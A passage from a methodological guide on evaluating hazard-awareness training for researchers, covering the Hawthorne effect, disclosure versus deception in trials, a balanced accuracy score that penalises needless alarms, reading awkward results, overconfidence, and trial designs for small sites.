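If the ethics board agrees, the evaluator could ask each person to consent to surveys and practice tasks, and tell everyone that it will use release records with names removed. Managers should never see individual results, because people who think their answers could affect their contracts may refuse to take part or say whatever seems safest.

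People may also behave differently because they know someone is studying them. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where output rose among closely supervised workers during studies in the 1920s and 1930s. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies designed to look for such effects. Most found some evidence of them, but the studies varied too much to show how large the effects are or when they occur.

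In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe a possible example from their own trial, which tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both arms of the trial, while public health data showed a decrease. If review requests rise equally in Mara's trained and waiting groups, the course probably isn't the reason, though being watched might be.

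Some problems of this kind remain even with a comparison group. Waiting groups may pick up ideas from trained ones, which makes the course look less effective than it is. They may also put off thinking about misuse until their turn comes, which exaggerates its effect.

Keeping people unaware that they are in a trial is possible but difficult. *The challenges of keeping clinicians unaware of their participation* (Kuo, Woodall and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in New Zealand that compared doctors and midwives as leaders in introducing a treatment guideline. The researchers feared that the two professions would compete if they knew about the trial. They got permission from the chief executives of regional health boards and told the clinicians that the study was an audit, which they acknowledge was deception. Full approval took three ethics applications and 13 months, and the researchers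 never measured whether the clinicians remained unaware of the trial.

Secrecy would probably do more harm than good in a test of hazard awareness training. Researchers taking the course are expected to be open about risks, and they might reasonably resent finding out that their employer had misled them. It is better to tell everyone that the organisation is studying release practices while it introduces the course, without saying which measure matters most. Routine records help because people stop noticing a log that has run for months. Staff can also agree in advance to occasional practice tasks without knowing the dates, as employees in the phishing trial didn't know when the next fake email would arrive.

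### Count missed hazards and needless alarms together

A count of hazards reported rewards people who report everything. A better score gives equal weight to catching hazardous projects and letting harmless ones through:

balanced accuracy = (share of hazardous projects flagged + share of harmless projects passed) ÷ 2

Someone who flags every project, or none, scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. In this invented example, a group assesses ten hazardous and ten harmless projects before the course, and the last two rows show two possible results afterwards.

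| | Hazardous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | All flags | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 | 0.65 |
| After, if people only become more cautious | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 13 | 0.65 |
| After, if people get better at telling them apart | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 | 0.80 |

An evaluator who counted flags would prefer the second row, where people flag more projects but are no better at judging which ones are dangerous.

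More caution can still be worthwhile, since a missed hazard may be far worse than a wasted review. An organisation could give three quarters of the weight to hazards caught. The second row would then score 0.73 and the third 0.75. But someone who flagged everything would also score 0.75, so the evaluator should report the two shares alongside any combined score. The organisation should choose the weights before it sees the results.

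This score is easy to calculate for practice tasks and written cases because they have known answers. Real releases don't have known answers, so a few experienced reviewers can rate a random sample without knowing who made each release or whether anyone flagged it. The sample has to include unflagged projects, or missed hazards will never show up. The evaluator should report any disagreement between reviewers instead of forcing an answer.

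The score should be based on the hazards people name, not the number of review requests they send, because someone can request a review without raising an alarm.

### Decide in advance how to read awkward results

Mumford lists two possible signs that ethics training has worked at a university: fewer cases reaching officials, and students referring breaches for investigation. Each makes sense alone, but if both a fall and a rise in cases count as success, no result can count against the course.

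More reports could mean that there are more hazards, that people notice more of them, or that they raise more false alarms. Randomising largely rules out the first explanation for a difference between the groups, because a new and riskier kind of model should affect the trained and waiting groups about equally. The accuracy score helps to distinguish noticing more hazards from raising more false alarms.

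Mumford's own programme at the University of Oklahoma, which trained about 600 students a year, provides more informative evidence. After it began, the graduate dean received fewer false complaints and heard about serious incidents sooner, and the people reporting them had taken the course. Better judgement could explain this pattern, but there was no comparison group, so other changes at the university could too. The evidence also rests on an assessment that the dean and the programme's director made in discussion.

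Knowledge or attitudes may improve while conduct seems to stay the same. In the 2026 follow-up by Plemmons and colleagues, 19 laboratories each held a 90-minute discussion about managing their data. Members later reported large improvements, such as a gain of 1.57 standard deviations in understanding the reasons for a data management plan. The researchers also collected written plans from 12 of the laboratories before and after the discussion, and 9 had changed nothing in theirs.

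The reported gains are uncertain because the laboratories weren't randomised and the comparison group came from the earlier trial at another university. But the discussion may have changed more than what people said, because the written plan may have been the wrong thing to check. In later interviews with nine members, one laboratory head said the group had set up shared spreadsheets for its experiments instead of writing a plan. An evaluator should ask a few researchers beforehand where a real change would show up.

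If review requests don't rise in Mara's department, the organisation should first check how many people had anything to release, and then how precise the result is. Suppose each arm has 100 people in groups of ten, and 12% of trained researchers and 8% of the others ask for a review. Allowing for the clustering, the data would fit anything from a drop of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 14, so the result can't show whether the course worked. If the range is narrow and close to zero, and people did learn the material, the organisation should look for obstacles outside the classroom before it buys a longer course.

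Training may also make people overconfident, as Antes and colleagues suspected of ordinary research ethics courses. Evaluators can check for this by giving people a practice task before and after the course, and asking each time what share of the hazards they think they found. Suppose they guess 60% and find 50% before the course, then guess 85% and find 55% afterwards. Their skill has improved a little, but their overconfidence has tripled from 10 percentage points to 30. They may then ask for help less often, so this result would be a reason to change the course even if quiz scores rose.

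### If the site is too small for a trial

A department with 40 researchers in four groups can't run the trial described above. With two groups in each arm, the trial would have 80% power only to detect an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of ethics courses. There are also only six ways to choose two groups out of four, so even if both trained groups did best, that result would occur by chance at least one time in six. Without further assumptions about the data, a trial needs at least eight groups for a comparison between them to reach 5% two-sided significance.

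The best solution is to pool sites. Seven departments with six groups each would supply the 42 groups needed to detect a rise from 5% to 15%. They would have to agree on one course, one main behaviour and one way to count it, and each should randomise its own groups so that differences between departments cancel out. Recruiting enough individual volunteers is hard. Bruton and colleagues had to send 2,800 invitations to recruit just enough scientists to detect an effect of 0.4.

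Another option is a stepped wedge trial, which staggers the start of the training. Six groups might take the course in random order, two every three months, while the evaluator counts requests in all six throughout. The evaluator can then compare each group's requests before and after the course, and in some circumstances the trial needs fewer groups than one that trains half now and half later. The usual sample-size formulas don't apply, and Hargreaves and colleagues recommend simulating the trial as the most flexible way to work out the sample size.

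This design's weakness is that most of the trained months come late in the year. If a voice fraud makes the news in September, requests may rise everywhere just as the last groups finish the course. The analysis therefore has to adjust for the date, and Hargreaves and colleagues advise also reporting comparisons between trained and untrained groups within the same period. Those comparisons will be rough with only six groups. A staggered start makes most sense where the organisation would have introduced the course gradually anyway.

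A site that can do neither should still count how many researchers ask for a review, and report only what its design can support. It can test whether people learned the material, since that effect may be large, and have outsiders rate the requests it receives. It can also ask people who didn't request a review why not. It might report that 12 of 40 researchers asked for a review in the six months after the course, compared with 5 in the six months before, but that the department introduced a new upload page in the same period, so the course may not be the reason for the increase.
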